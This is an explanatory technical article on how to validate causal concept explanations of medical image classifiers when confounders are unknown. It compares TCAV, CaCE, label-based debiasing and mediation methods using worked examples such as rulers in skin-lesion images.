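# Validating causal concept explanations on medical images and in model audits when the true confounders are unknown

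## What is being tested and why the true confounders are unknown

A causal concept explanation is a claim that a feature a person can name, such as a ruler beside a mole, a scanner setting or the patient's sex, changes a machine-learning model's output by a certain amount. People who build, buy or regulate medical models want such claims because a model can do well on its test images for the wrong reasons. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that based its predictions on markers that differed between hospitals instead of on the lungs. The markers correlated with how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

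Checking a causal concept explanation means comparing the stated effect with the true one. This is fairly easy with synthetic images because the experimenter wrote the rules that produced them and can change one thing at a time. The experiments in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (2020) begin on synthetic data for this reason. The rules behind a hospital archive are not fully known, because people chose which lesions to photograph, with which camera and at which clinic, without recording all their reasons.

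### One skin-lesion classifier

A neural network for detecting melanoma takes a dermoscopic image (a magnified photograph of a skin lesion) and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Developers often train such networks on the ISIC 2019 collection. According to *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026), the collection holds 25,331 images from several international centres, and hair, surgical ink, ruler bars and dark circular borders obscure the lesions.

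A concept is a feature that a person can name and recognise in an input. Dermatologists have a list of concepts for melanoma, the ABCDE rule: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, evolving. A ruler in the image is also a concept. It becomes a shortcut if the model relies on it because it predicted the label in the training data, even though it is not a sign of the disease. Rulers are plausible shortcuts because clinicians measure the lesions that worry them (*CAMEO*, 2026). *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found a single unit in a skin-lesion network that encodes the measurement scale bar, and the network used that unit slightly more for melanoma.

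Accuracy figures tend not to reveal this. Validation and test images often contain the same accidental correlations as the training images, as Delzer and Bender point out, so a model that relies on rulers keeps its high score until it is used at a clinic that takes its images differently.

### Probes and concept activation vectors

Auditors often look for shortcuts in a network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes on the way from the pixels to the score. The simplest tool is the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. The auditor collects one layer's activations for photographs with and without rulers and trains a linear model to tell the two groups apart. If the model succeeds on new photographs, the ruler's presence can be decoded from that layer.

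A probe can show that information is decodable from a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the standard warning that this alone does not show whether the model depends on the information. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) give an example in *ICON decomposition*. They pasted an artificial microscope-lens artefact into skin images and compared two networks, one that had learned to use the artefact and one trained without it. The early layers of both networks encoded the artefact because it was in the images. In the network trained without it, the later layers filtered it out before it could affect the prediction.

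In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) define a concept by a set of examples, such as photographs of striped things, and train a linear classifier to separate the model's activations for those examples from its activations for random pictures. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They then measure how the score for a class changes when the activations move a tiny step in that direction (a directional derivative). The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which the class score rises. It counts only the sign of the change, so a concept that slightly raises the class score for every image gets the same 1.0 as one that decides every classification.

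Testing a concept activation vector (CAV) involves changing the model's activations, which a probe does not do. But the direction of that change comes from example images. If the images with rulers mostly show dark lesions, the "ruler" direction will probably also largely represent lesion darkness.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Shalit and Kim (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, wrote down the quantity that an auditor actually wants. With X for the image, f(X) for the model's output and C for a concept that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

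E[f(X) | do(C=1)] − E[f(X) | do(C=0)]

E stands for an average over images, and "do" means setting the concept by intervention while everything it does not cause stays the same. This differs from selecting photographs that already contain a ruler, because those photographs also differ from the rest in whatever led someone to use one. Changes that the concept causes count as part of its effect. For example, darkening a lesion also raises its contrast with the surrounding skin, so a model that responds to contrast also responds to darkness. The average can be taken over any set of images, such as only those the model got wrong, and the result may depend on the set.

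The formula concerns what changes the model's output, not what is associated with melanoma. Dark pigment may be a good sign of melanoma and still have no effect on a particular model, while a ruler in the image can have a large effect even though it has no bearing on the tissue. An explanation is faithful when it agrees with what changes the model's output. A dermatologist who agrees that "dark pigment matters" has therefore confirmed something about melanoma, but may not have shown that the explanation is faithful.

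In a toy experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a popular score, TCAV, differed widely from this quantity. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, colouring 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars red, and the rest green. Given enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour. Flipping a bar's colour did not change the output, so the true effect was 0, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the maximum. When they raised the imbalance to 99% against 1%, the network relied on colour, with a true effect of 0.585. The TCAV score was still 1.0, so an auditor who saw only the TCAV scores could not have told the two networks apart.

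### Confounding in training and confounding in the audit

A confounder is a variable that influences a concept and also, by another route, the label or the model's output, so that the two are correlated without one causing the other. Confounding between a concept and the label is a different problem from confounding between a concept and the model's output, though people often conflate them.

In the training data, the confounding is between concept and label. Clinicians use a ruler when a lesion looks suspicious, and suspicious lesions more often turn out to be melanomas, so rulers predict the label and the network may learn to use them. If it does, the ruler has a real effect on the network's output. An estimate that shows this effect is correct, even if the effect is undesirable, and a statistical correction that removed it would be a mistake.

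The model is no longer learning by the time of the audit. The auditor runs it on an audit dataset, a set of held-out images with concept labels, and the confounding is now between the concept and the model's output. Suppose the lesions with rulers in this dataset are darker than the others, and the model gives darker lesions higher scores. Scores will then be higher on the ruler images even if the model doesn't use rulers, in which case reporting rulers as important would be a false alarm.

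Rane and colleagues deliberately created both situations. Their microscope artefact was a planted confounder, meaning an artefact that the experimenter inserts at a chosen rate to measure the model's reliance on it. Networks trained on melanoma images with the artefact relied on it more heavily the more often it appeared. They then took the network trained without the artefact and audited it on nine datasets, in which the correlation between artefact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. For this network the artefact is a negative control concept, one that the model cannot be using, so the correct score was zero on every dataset. The linear probe's score still rose with the correlation, up to 12% of the importance it spread over all the artefacts and diagnoses.

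The same variable often confounds both the training data and the audit data, because the two tend to come from the same collection. Higher scores on ruler images could then reflect a shortcut in the model or a correlation in the audit data. Retraining the model to remove its reliance on rulers makes sense if it learned the shortcut, but is wasted effort if the correlation is only in the audit data.

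### A worked example with rulers

Suppose a model gives every dark lesion a score of 0.9 and every light one 0.1, whether or not the image contains a ruler. In the audit dataset, 80% of lesions with rulers are dark, compared with 20% of those without.

The average score with a ruler is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Without a ruler it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The raw difference is 0.48, even though the concept's true effect is 0.

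If the auditor knows which lesions are dark, the remedy is easy. Compare dark lesions with dark lesions and light with light, then average the two differences according to how common each group is. Statisticians call this back-door adjustment, and with Z for the confounder its formula is

E[f(X) | do(C=c)] = Σ_z E[f(X) | C=c, Z=z] · P(Z=z)

The score is 0.9 for dark lesions and 0.1 for light ones, with or without a ruler, so the ruler's estimated effect is 0, which is correct.

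Now let the darkness labels be wrong at random for 10% of the images, which would not be a scandalous rate for human annotation. The comparison within labelled groups looks like this:

| Images compared | Mean score with ruler | Mean score without ruler | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Truly dark | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Truly light | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Labelled dark, 10% of labels wrong | 0.878 | 0.654 | about 0.22 |
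| Labelled light, 10% of labels wrong | 0.346 | 0.122 | about 0.22 |

Almost half of the false effect remains because lesions with the same label still differ in how often they are really dark. Of the lesions labelled dark, 97% really are dark if there is a ruler, but only 69% if there is none, because dark lesions are scarce there and mislabelled light ones make up more of the group. An error rate of 5% would still leave a false effect of about 0.13, and 20% would leave about 0.35. More images would not remove the error, since even a million photographs would only make the estimate of 0.22 more precise.

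Epidemiologists know this problem well. In *Quantitative Bias Analysis for a Misclassified Confounder*, Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2020) simulated treatment studies with a true effect of 1 and a yes/no confounder that was recorded correctly for 90% of the people who had it and 95% of those who did not. Across four scenarios and two standard methods of adjustment, the average estimate was off by between −0.42 and +0.32, so the error can make an effect look too small or too large. Labelling the rulers perfectly would not fix this. In the simulations of *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions*, error in the confounder alone was enough to push the estimated effect of a perfectly measured exposure away from zero.

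Nab and colleagues also describe one exception, in which adjusting for the faulty record is enough because whoever assigns the treatment relies on that record. This would apply to a clinic that placed rulers according to the darkness recorded in the patient's file. But normally the clinician looks at the lesion itself, and an annotator labels the photograph later.

If nobody labelled darkness, an auditor cannot correct for it using the existing photographs and scores. Suppose a second model ignores darkness and responds only to rulers and to fine skin texture, which is distributed equally across images with and without rulers. It gives a score of 0.9 to 80% of the textures when a ruler is in the frame and to 20% when there is none, and 0.1 to the rest. Within each ruler group, its scores have the same distribution as the first model's, but its true ruler effect is 0.48. An auditor who has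 only the ruler labels and the scores cannot tell which of the two models produced them.

### Why having the model does not settle it

The auditor can still run the model on any picture, which nearly solves the problem for rulers. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, used photographs of 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) and digitally overlaid six scale bars from different manufacturers, one at a time. They then ran a commercial classifier on the images. Without bars, it correctly cleared 87.9% of the benign moles. With four of the six bars, that figure fell to between 0 and 43.9%. Darkness, clinic and patient cannot explain the drop, because none of them changed.

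Even in this clean result, only four of the six bars did the damage, so "a ruler" is not one concept with one effect, and the effect of do(C=1) is undefined until someone specifies which ruler. Nab and colleagues list the same condition, that a treatment must not have several versions, among the standard assumptions for medical treatments.

Asymmetry is much harder. Making a round mole lopsided means moving its border, which changes its outline, the spread of its pigment and quite possibly its area and largest diameter. Several of those features are on the dermatologist's list in their own right. The result is a counterfactual image, an edited or generated version that shows how the picture would look if a chosen feature were different. The change in score therefore includes the model's response to everything else the edit altered. Goyal and colleagues trace the difficulty to the step from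 concepts to image, which depends on skin, light, cameras and clinicians through a mechanism nobody knows. The step from image to output is known, because anyone with the model can compute it.

Imperfect edits are therefore one reason an auditor's estimate differs from the true effect. Adjusting for confounders instead avoids the editing but introduces two other sources of error.

People can adjust only for concepts that somebody has listed. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes this limit as inherent to probes, because the investigator has to choose the property beforehand. The back-door formula is correct only if it includes every concept that helps to produce the image and also affects the concept under study. Goyal and colleagues concede that there is no way to guarantee this, though they think partial control is still better than none in most cases. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned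 Machine Learning* (2023), a survey of causal methods, adds that back-door adjustment is hard to apply directly when the confounder is unobserved. Sometimes there are signs that the list is too short. Rane and colleagues used a list of 30 concepts plus age itself to audit a model that predicts age from brain scans, and about 22% of the variation in its predictions remained unexplained. That remainder may come from missing concepts, which it does not identify, or from listed ones that the network encodes in a way that a linear method cannot capture.

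The other gap is noisy labels, which caused the problem in the ruler example. How often annotators get "dark" or "asymmetric" wrong in a given archive is unknown unless several of them label the same images. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* gives a hint of what to expect. Readers judged from photographs whether a melanoma had begun to invade, and their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.56 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Spotting a ruler is surely easier than making that difficult diagnosis, but judging an irregular border may not be.

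### Estimand and identifiability

Causal inference has names for the two things that went wrong in these examples. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that interpretability research should adopt these names. Their argument is about language models, but it applies to images with little change.

An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. A probe's estimand is decodability. The causal concept effect is a different estimand, so a probe score does not estimate it, however high the score is. Joshi and colleagues sort such questions onto the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung concerns whether A is associated with B, the middle one whether changing A changes B, and the top one whether changing A would have changed B for this particular input. Evidence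 from one rung does not justify claims on a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. They coded the claims by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers often use loosely, so the figure is better evidence of careless wording than of wrong results.

The estimand needs to be stated carefully because "the effect of a concept" can mean more than one quantity. Suppose a model scores lesions using both their darkness and the presence of a ruler. If a lesion had been lighter when the patient arrived, the clinician might not have used a ruler, and the score would drop for both reasons. If someone lightens the lesion in the finished photograph, the ruler remains and the score drops only because of the change in darkness. Both are effects of darkness, but their values differ, so two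 methods that each estimate one of them correctly will appear to contradict each other.

An estimand is identifiable if the available evidence fixes its value. In the ruler example with no darkness labels, the effect is not identifiable, because a model with an effect of 0 and another with an effect of 0.48 produce the same data. Joshi and colleagues tie identifiability to the variation the investigator observes. Nobody can test whether a text model treats sentiment separately from topic without cases where one changes and the other does not. Similarly, no method can separate asymmetry from size in an archive where asymmetric lesions are always large.

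Joshi and colleagues argue that a method's success on a practical task is informative only if it rules out the other explanations that would have succeeded on the same task. They are replying to researchers who would judge a method by its success on a well-chosen task alone. Their argument seems right for audits. A method that reports that every model uses rulers will be correct on all the models that do, but that record doesn't help an auditor judge whether the next model uses them.

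Pasting a ruler into photographs comes close to identifying the effect of that particular ruler in those particular photographs. Nobody can cleanly edit the asymmetry in these photographs, so its effect can be identified only by assuming that the list of confounders is complete and their labels are accurate. Label noise can be measured by having several people label the same images, but Goyal and colleagues note that the absence of hidden confounding cannot be tested statistically without further strong assumptions.

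## Methods that estimate a concept's causal effect and what each assumes

Nobody can test directly for hidden confounding, so every method for estimating a concept's effect relies on some assumption about it. The assumption may concern the choice of example images, the quality of a generated image, the diagnosis label, or the meaning of a group of hidden units. Auditors can use a method's assumption to decide which errors to look for.

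### TCAV and correlated concepts

Most later work on concept explanations either builds on TCAV or tries to repair it. Kim and colleagues gave no causal graph for it. The directional derivative behind the TCAV score, for an image x, is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here v is the CAV, a(x) is the layer's activations, h is the rest of the network up to the class score, and ∇h is how fast the class score changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of images with a positive S(x).

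This share can describe the concept's effect only if the concept examples and the comparison images differ, on average, in nothing but the concept. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that for several common ways of computing a CAV, v is the average activation of the concept examples minus that of the comparison images, exactly or nearly, and up to scale. Any other difference between the two averages therefore also becomes part of v.

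The earlier model scores lesions by darkness alone, 0.9 for dark and 0.1 for light. Suppose one layer has a unit that equals 1 for dark lesions and another that equals 1 when there is a ruler. If 80% of lesions with a ruler are dark and 20% of those without, the average activations are (0.8, 1) with a ruler and (0.2, 0) without, so their difference v is (0.6, 1). The model's score rises by 0.8 when the darkness unit goes from 0 to 1 and does not depend on the ruler unit. S(x) is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for every image, the same as the raw difference in scores in the ruler example. Because S(x) is positive for every image, the TCAV score is 1.0, although the ruler's true effect is 0.

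The correlation need not be strong. If 51% of lesions with rulers and 49% of those without were dark, S(x) would fall to 0.016 but remain positive everywhere, so the TCAV score would still be 1.0. In this simplified case, a classifier that found the ruler unit would avoid the problem, because that unit separates the two groups perfectly. The problem did occur in Goyal and colleagues' coloured-bar experiment, where TCAV gave the maximum score to a colour the network did not use.

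To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV against different random images, typically 500 times, and keep the concept only if the average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5. This removes directions that arise by chance, but a confounded direction passes easily because it is stable across runs. In the ruler example, repeated runs give a score of 1.0.

Balancing the example images for darkness would fix the ruler example, provided someone has labelled darkness. It would also expose another weakness, which is that TCAV scores can vary between runs. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The variance of the TCAV score need not fall in the same way, because when an image has zero sensitivity, the slightest noise in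 v decides the sign. Images have zero sensitivity when the model ignores the concept. Averaging the score over s independent runs reduces its variance as 1/s. The paper also summarises earlier findings that a concept's direction changes with the layer and the example dataset, and mixes with the directions for related concepts.

To check TCAV, Kim and colleagues wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, varying how often the caption was wrong, and used each network's accuracy on photographs without captions as a rough reference for how much it relied on the picture. TCAV followed this reference closely. For cabs, both indicated that every network relied mainly on the picture, and for cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. This is decent evidence that TCAV can distinguish a caption from a picture, but accuracy without captions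 does not measure the causal effect of a caption on the score.

Their medical example is a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 to 4. At grade 4, the signs doctors use got high scores and an irrelevant sign got a low one. At grade 1, a type of aneurysm typical of grade 2 scored fairly high, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. One doctor reviewed the results and wanted the network to give that sign less weight. The network's errors make the result plausible, but any other feature that tends to accompany the aneurysms could have produced the same score.

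### CaCE and generated counterfactuals

Goyal and colleagues start from a causal graph in which concepts cause the image and the image causes the model's output. The concepts can also be correlated with one another through causes that the graph leaves out. In equations,

(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ) = h(ε_C)

I = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, ε_I)

where I is the image, the ε terms are independent noise, and g is whatever process turns concepts into pixels. Intervening on C₀ means overriding its value in the first line and leaving the rest alone. This makes no sense for concepts that exclude each other, as they acknowledge. Nobody can set "border regular" to present in a lesion and leave "border irregular" present too.

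Since g is unknown for real photographs, they replace it with a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE is a pair of neural networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that turns a code back into an image. This one also takes the concept label and the class label as inputs, so one can keep the code and change only the concept. They train the VAE on the classifier's training data and estimate the effect in two ways.

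Dec-CaCE draws a random code z and decodes it twice, with and without the concept:

Dec-CaCE = average over z of f(D(z, C=1, L)) − f(D(z, C=0, L))

D is the decoder, L is the class label and f is the classifier being tested. EncDec-CaCE instead starts with a real test image, encodes it and decodes it with the concept changed. In one example, a classifier that sorts faces by sex gave a photograph of someone in glasses a 0.88 probability of showing a woman. It gave the generated version without glasses 0.40, so this photograph contributed 0.48 to the average. In that classifier's training data, 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses.

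The estimate is correct if, once the label is fixed, no other variable influences both the concept and the rest of the image, and if the decoder changes only what the concept itself would change. If most rulers in the training images appear next to dark lesions, the decoder may darken the lesion when it adds a ruler. Goyal and colleagues similarly warn that cars may appear when the decoder should add a bicycle, and they expect the VAE to reduce confounding but not remove it.

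Their most useful check pasted the same object, at a fixed size and position, into photographs of bathrooms and showers. They could paste or omit the object at will, so they knew its true effect on the classifier. These are the results for the bathroom class:

| Bathrooms / showers with the object | True effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | Raw difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
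| 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 | 0.791 | 0.988 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.31 | 0.291 | 0.49 | 0.944 |

Dec-CaCE's estimates are always within about 0.06 of the true effect, while EncDec-CaCE's are half the true effect or less when the imbalance is greatest. An auditor who had the table without the column of true effects could not tell which method to trust.

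This check was also easier than one on a hospital archive would be. The only confounder was the room type, which was correlated with the object and is the class label that the VAE's decoder receives as an input. The experiment therefore shows that the estimator can handle a known confounder, but it doesn't test what happens with an unrecorded one.

In a more natural test, Goyal and colleagues estimated the effect of blonde hair on a classifier of sex, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The true effect was unknown, so they used an estimate based on edits by another image generator, StarGAN, as a stand-in. With 99% of the women and 1% of the men blonde, StarGAN gave 0.523, Dec-CaCE 0.585 and EncDec-CaCE 0.513. EncDec-CaCE was now closer than Dec-CaCE to the StarGAN figure at every imbalance they tried, perhaps because both it and StarGAN worked by editing real test images.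 Two generators can also agree and both be wrong, for example if both add make-up along with blonde hair.

They suggest two diagnostic tests for data where the true effect is unknown, and ran both on coloured handwritten digits. The first uses the class label as the concept, so the effect should be close to its upper limit. They measured 0.152 against a limit of 0.2. The second adds a dummy mark to a random half of the images as a negative control, which should have no effect, and they measured 0.003. Both tests are easy to run and worth running. But because the dummy mark was random, it was not correlated with anything else in the images. An estimator can pass this test and still misestimate the effect of a ruler that tends to appear with dark lesions.

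The generative approach is still in use. *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* combines a causal model of how concepts influence one another with a generator that turns the concepts into images. It demonstrates the method on CelebA and leaves tests of the explanations' fidelity to future work.

### Removing confounding with the label

In *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman work with concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts from the image and then predict the label from those concepts alone. They worry that something in the scene affects both the image and the annotator's concept labels. For instance, green light on a bird changes the photograph and also leads the annotator to record a green back.

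Their causal graph runs from the label to the true concepts and from there to the image. A hidden confounder u influences both the image and the recorded concepts. The label can also influence the image directly, which allows for signs missing from the concept list. With y for the label, d for the true concepts, c for the recorded ones and x for the image:

d = f₁(y) + noise

c = d + h(u)

x = f₂(u, d) + f₃(y) + noise

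The remedy comes from instrumental variables, a technique that economists use when a hidden factor affects both a cause and its outcome. They look for a third variable, the instrument, that influences the cause but is independent of the hidden factor. They predict the cause from the instrument and then use the predicted values, which the hidden factor cannot have influenced. Bahadori and Heckerman use the label as their instrument. They average the recorded concepts for each label, which gives

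E[c | y] = f₁(y) + E[h(u)] + a constant

The confounder now adds the same amount for every label, so subtracting the overall mean removes it. A network then learns to predict these averages from the image, and another model predicts the label from the network's predictions. The averages can also replace the recorded concepts in TCAV.

All of this depends on u being independent of y. Suppose we apply the method to chest X-rays from two hospitals of equal size, and only hospital A prints a marker in the corner of its X-rays. The concept is "marker visible". The marker is unrelated to pneumonia, so f₁ is flat and a correct method should discard the concept.

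If hospital A supplies half of the pneumonia images and half of the healthy ones, E[h(u) | y] is 0.5 for both labels, and subtracting the mean correctly leaves nothing. But if hospital A treats sicker patients and supplies 80% of the pneumonia images and 20% of the healthy ones, E[h(u) | y] is 0.8 for pneumonia and 0.2 for healthy. Subtracting one overall mean cannot remove this difference of 0.6, and the network learns to predict it from the image, where the marker is visible. The "debiased" explanation then lists the marker as a reason for pneumonia.

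Estimates for genuine signs of disease can also be biased. If annotators at hospital A tick "hazy lung" 30 percentage points more often for the same lungs, and the share of patients from hospital A is 60 percentage points higher among the sick than among the healthy, the difference in how often the two groups are labelled "hazy lung" grows by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

This is a serious limitation for audits, because a shortcut predicts the label in the training data, so the confounder behind it cannot be independent of the label. The method can remove a nuisance such as green light, which is equally common for every diagnosis, but it cannot be relied on to remove the hospital markers in pneumonia images that Delzer and Bender describe. An auditor who knows where each image came from can check for this dependence by tabulating hospitals against diagnoses. If nobody recorded the source, the auditor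 may not be able to detect the problem from the images, concepts and labels alone.

A yes/no diagnosis is also a problem because each concept's average then takes only two values, one for sick patients and one for healthy ones. Every debiased concept is therefore a rescaled version of the diagnosis, and an auditor who ranks "hazy lung" and "enlarged heart" learns little about what each contributes. The problem is much smaller in the original experiments, where the bird data have 200 labels.

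Bahadori and Heckerman first tested their method on synthetic vectors for which they knew the true concepts. The ordinary procedure stayed biased no matter how many samples they generated. Their method came closer to the true concepts, and with enough data it recovered them perfectly when the label and the confounder acted along separate directions. However, they had drawn the confounder independently of the label, so the data satisfied the method's assumption by design.

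The check on real images used 11,788 photographs of birds annotated for 312 concepts. One photograph of a pelagic cormorant contained so much green that the annotator marked the bird's back as definitely green (1.0). The debiased model predicted 0.11, close to the species average of 0.12. This correction is sensible for a cormorant, but patients with the same diagnosis vary far more than birds of one species, and the same procedure would pull an unusual patient's signs towards the average for the disease.

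There is no reference effect for the birds, so they used a procedure called remove and retrain. They ranked the concepts, deleted the lowest-ranked 10%, retrained the part of the model that predicts species from concepts, and measured its accuracy. They repeated this with larger shares of the concepts deleted, up to 95%. Accuracy fell less, relative to its starting point, with the debiased ranking than with the ordinary one. The debiased model also started with higher accuracy, with the right species among its top five guesses for 49.3% of the images instead of 39.5%.

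This check can show which concepts a newly trained predictor can do without, but not which ones an existing model uses, because each deletion produces a different model. It also would not have caught the error with the hospital marker. The marker predicts pneumonia in that archive, so deleting it would lower the accuracy and appear to confirm its high rank.

### Radiology concepts as mediators

*Using Causal Analysis for Conceptual Deep Learning Explanation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) directly changes the internal activations of a trained classifier. The researchers used MIMIC-CXR, which contains about 473,000 chest X-rays and 206,000 radiology reports, and software that records whether a report affirms, denies or omits each finding, so they did not have to collect example images for every concept.

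One method trains a sparse linear probe for each concept, which can use only a few of a layer's hidden units. It treats the units the probe selects as a mediator, a variable through which a cause has its effect. In the method's causal graph, the image affects the output by two routes, one through the selected units and one through all the others.

They also need a change in the image whose effect they can trace. An image generator produces a counterfactual image x′ that resembles the original x but reverses the classifier's decision. They run both images through the network, take the concept's units from x′ and all the other units from x, and let the network finish its calculation. With V for the concept's units, W for the others and Φ for the rest of the network, the indirect effect is

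IE = E[ Φ(V(x′), W(x)) / Φ(V(x), W(x)) − 1 ]

The direct effect reverses the swap, keeping V(x) and taking W(x′). Both effects are proportional changes, so they are not comparable with a causal concept effect. For example, a rise in score from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as 1, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 counts as 0.2.

Swapping the units is a real intervention because the auditor has the whole network, so no hidden variable can interfere with that step. The method does assume that the units are labeled correctly. It measures the effect of "enlarged heart" only if the selected units respond to an enlarged heart and not to things that often accompany it. Singla and colleagues observed that the same unit can be relevant to several concepts. The generator makes this problem worse because it may change anything that helps to reverse the decision. Suppose a unit selected for "enlarged heart" also responds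 to fluid around the lungs, which many of the same patients have. If the generator adds fluid, the unit's activation rises and the method attributes the effect to the enlarged heart.

They tested the method on classifiers for an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and fluid in the lungs. The counterfactual images nearly always reversed the decision, with total effects of 0.97, 0.89 and 0.96. The top-ranked concepts matched what clinicians associate with each diagnosis, and randomly selected units had small effects. TCAV ranked the same ten concepts highest, but in a different order.

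None of these results compares an estimate with a true effect. A classifier that uses a shortcut might still respond to some of the signs that clinicians expect. The agreement with TCAV could mean that both methods are right, but both choose their directions or units from the same correlated images, so they could make the same mistake. The random units are a useful control for the size of the effects, but not for a concept's correlation with a real cause.

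Singla and colleagues also built a small decision tree from the top concepts to imitate the classifier. Its recall (the share of positive cases it found) rose as they added the first concepts and then fell as they added lower-ranked ones. This suggests the ranking puts informative concepts first, but a concept can be informative even if the classifier doesn't use it.

*Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) describes XpertXAI, which also reads concepts from reports, using lists of phrases defined by radiologists. The paper also cites several recent bottleneck models that represent how concepts depend on one another. Better phrase lists should reduce errors in the concept labels, but they don't prevent hidden units from responding to more than one concept.

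### Building a model around its concepts

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses mediation during training. Its Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net) keeps an existing network frozen up to its last hidden layer and replaces the final step with a new encoder and output head. The encoder turns the hidden layer's activations into one vector per concept, and the output head calculates the prediction from those vectors alone. A vector's length represents whether the concept is present, and its direction represents how the concept appears in the input.

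The causal graph is a chain from input to hidden layer to concept vectors to output, so no hidden variable can affect the output except through the concepts. Rountree and colleagues therefore say that the usual assumption of no confounding between mediator and outcome holds by construction. They accordingly limit their claims to the effect of the wrapper's concept vectors on its own output.

The training objective adds three main conditions to ordinary accuracy. Here, h is the output head, M is all the concept vectors of an input, 0 is the state where every vector is zero, and h(j) is the output when only concept j is switched on.

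- Necessity: switching on an absent concept should leave h(M) unchanged.
- Sufficiency: h(0) plus the sum of h(j) − h(0) over the concepts that are present should equal the correct output.
- Independence: h(M) − h(0) should equal the sum of h(j) − h(0) over all concepts.

An optional fourth condition prevents a few of the present concepts from accounting for the whole effect. To switch on a concept that is absent from the input, the method draws a vector for it from a separate model of how each concept's vectors are distributed.

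Necessity is an odd condition for an audit. On images without a ruler, it holds only if adding "ruler" to the concept vectors changes nothing, so training pushes the ruler's effect on those images towards zero, whereas an auditor who suspects a shortcut wants to measure that effect, whatever it is. The condition makes more sense for the flight and driving tasks on which Rountree and colleagues tried it, where the alternatives exclude each other, such as an aircraft climbing or diving. Concepts in skin images can occur together, since a dark lesion can appear with or without a ruler.

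They evaluated the models by swapping concept vectors between similar test inputs whose labels differed in one respect, and measuring how much of the change in output came through concepts that were present. In the flight task, this share was 94.5% for CCW-Net, 88.1% for the same design without the three conditions, and 50.0% for an older design. In the driving task, the shares were 89.8%, 87.5% and 33.1%. Most of the improvement over the older design therefore came from the architecture. On bird photographs, they compared only architectures, using a somewhat different measure, and found 91.3% for theirs and 41.6% for a concept bottleneck model.

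A high percentage does not guarantee that each vector contains only its own concept. In the flight task, the calculation counts the change a concept produces even when its own label stays the same and another concept changes. Some of the effect attributed to "lead pursuit" can therefore come from information about climbing in its vector. In a skin model, the "dark pigment" vector could also encode whether a ruler is present. The vector's measured effect would be real, but its name would mislead the auditor into attributing the whole effect to pigment.

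When Rountree and colleagues corrupted 10% of the concept labels in ablation runs on the flight task, the share that passed through present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6%. Concept prediction accuracy stayed at about 96%, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed the change. Labelling only a tenth of the data reduced the share much less, to 93.3%. A hospital with a limited budget may do better to label fewer images carefully.

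CCW-Net also explains a different model from the one the auditor started with. In the driving task, its error in predicting the expert's actions was 0.0419, compared with 0.0015 for the older design, although both could complete the track. A hospital that already has a classifier would have to replace it with CCW-Net, or show that the two give the same outputs for the same reasons.

### Assumptions and warning signs

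The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* notes that researchers have not explored concept-based explanation extensively in medical imaging, possibly because users must supply example images for each concept. The last column of the table below covers only the checks in the papers that introduced the methods.

| Method | Main assumption | Sign that it fails | Medical check against a reference effect |
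|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Concept examples and comparison images differ only in the concept | The score changes when the two sets are balanced for a suspected confounder | No; one doctor reviewed results on retinal images |
| CaCE | No confounder remains once the label is fixed, and the decoder changes only the concept and its consequences | Generated pairs differ in other ways, or Dec-CaCE and EncDec-CaCE disagree | No; no medical images |
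| Debiasing with the label | The confounder is independent of the label | Hospitals, scanners or markers are more common with one diagnosis than another | No; synthetic vectors and birds |
| Mediation through hidden units | The selected units respond only to the named concept | The same units serve several concepts, or the counterfactual image changes several findings | No; chest X-rays, compared with TCAV and clinical knowledge |
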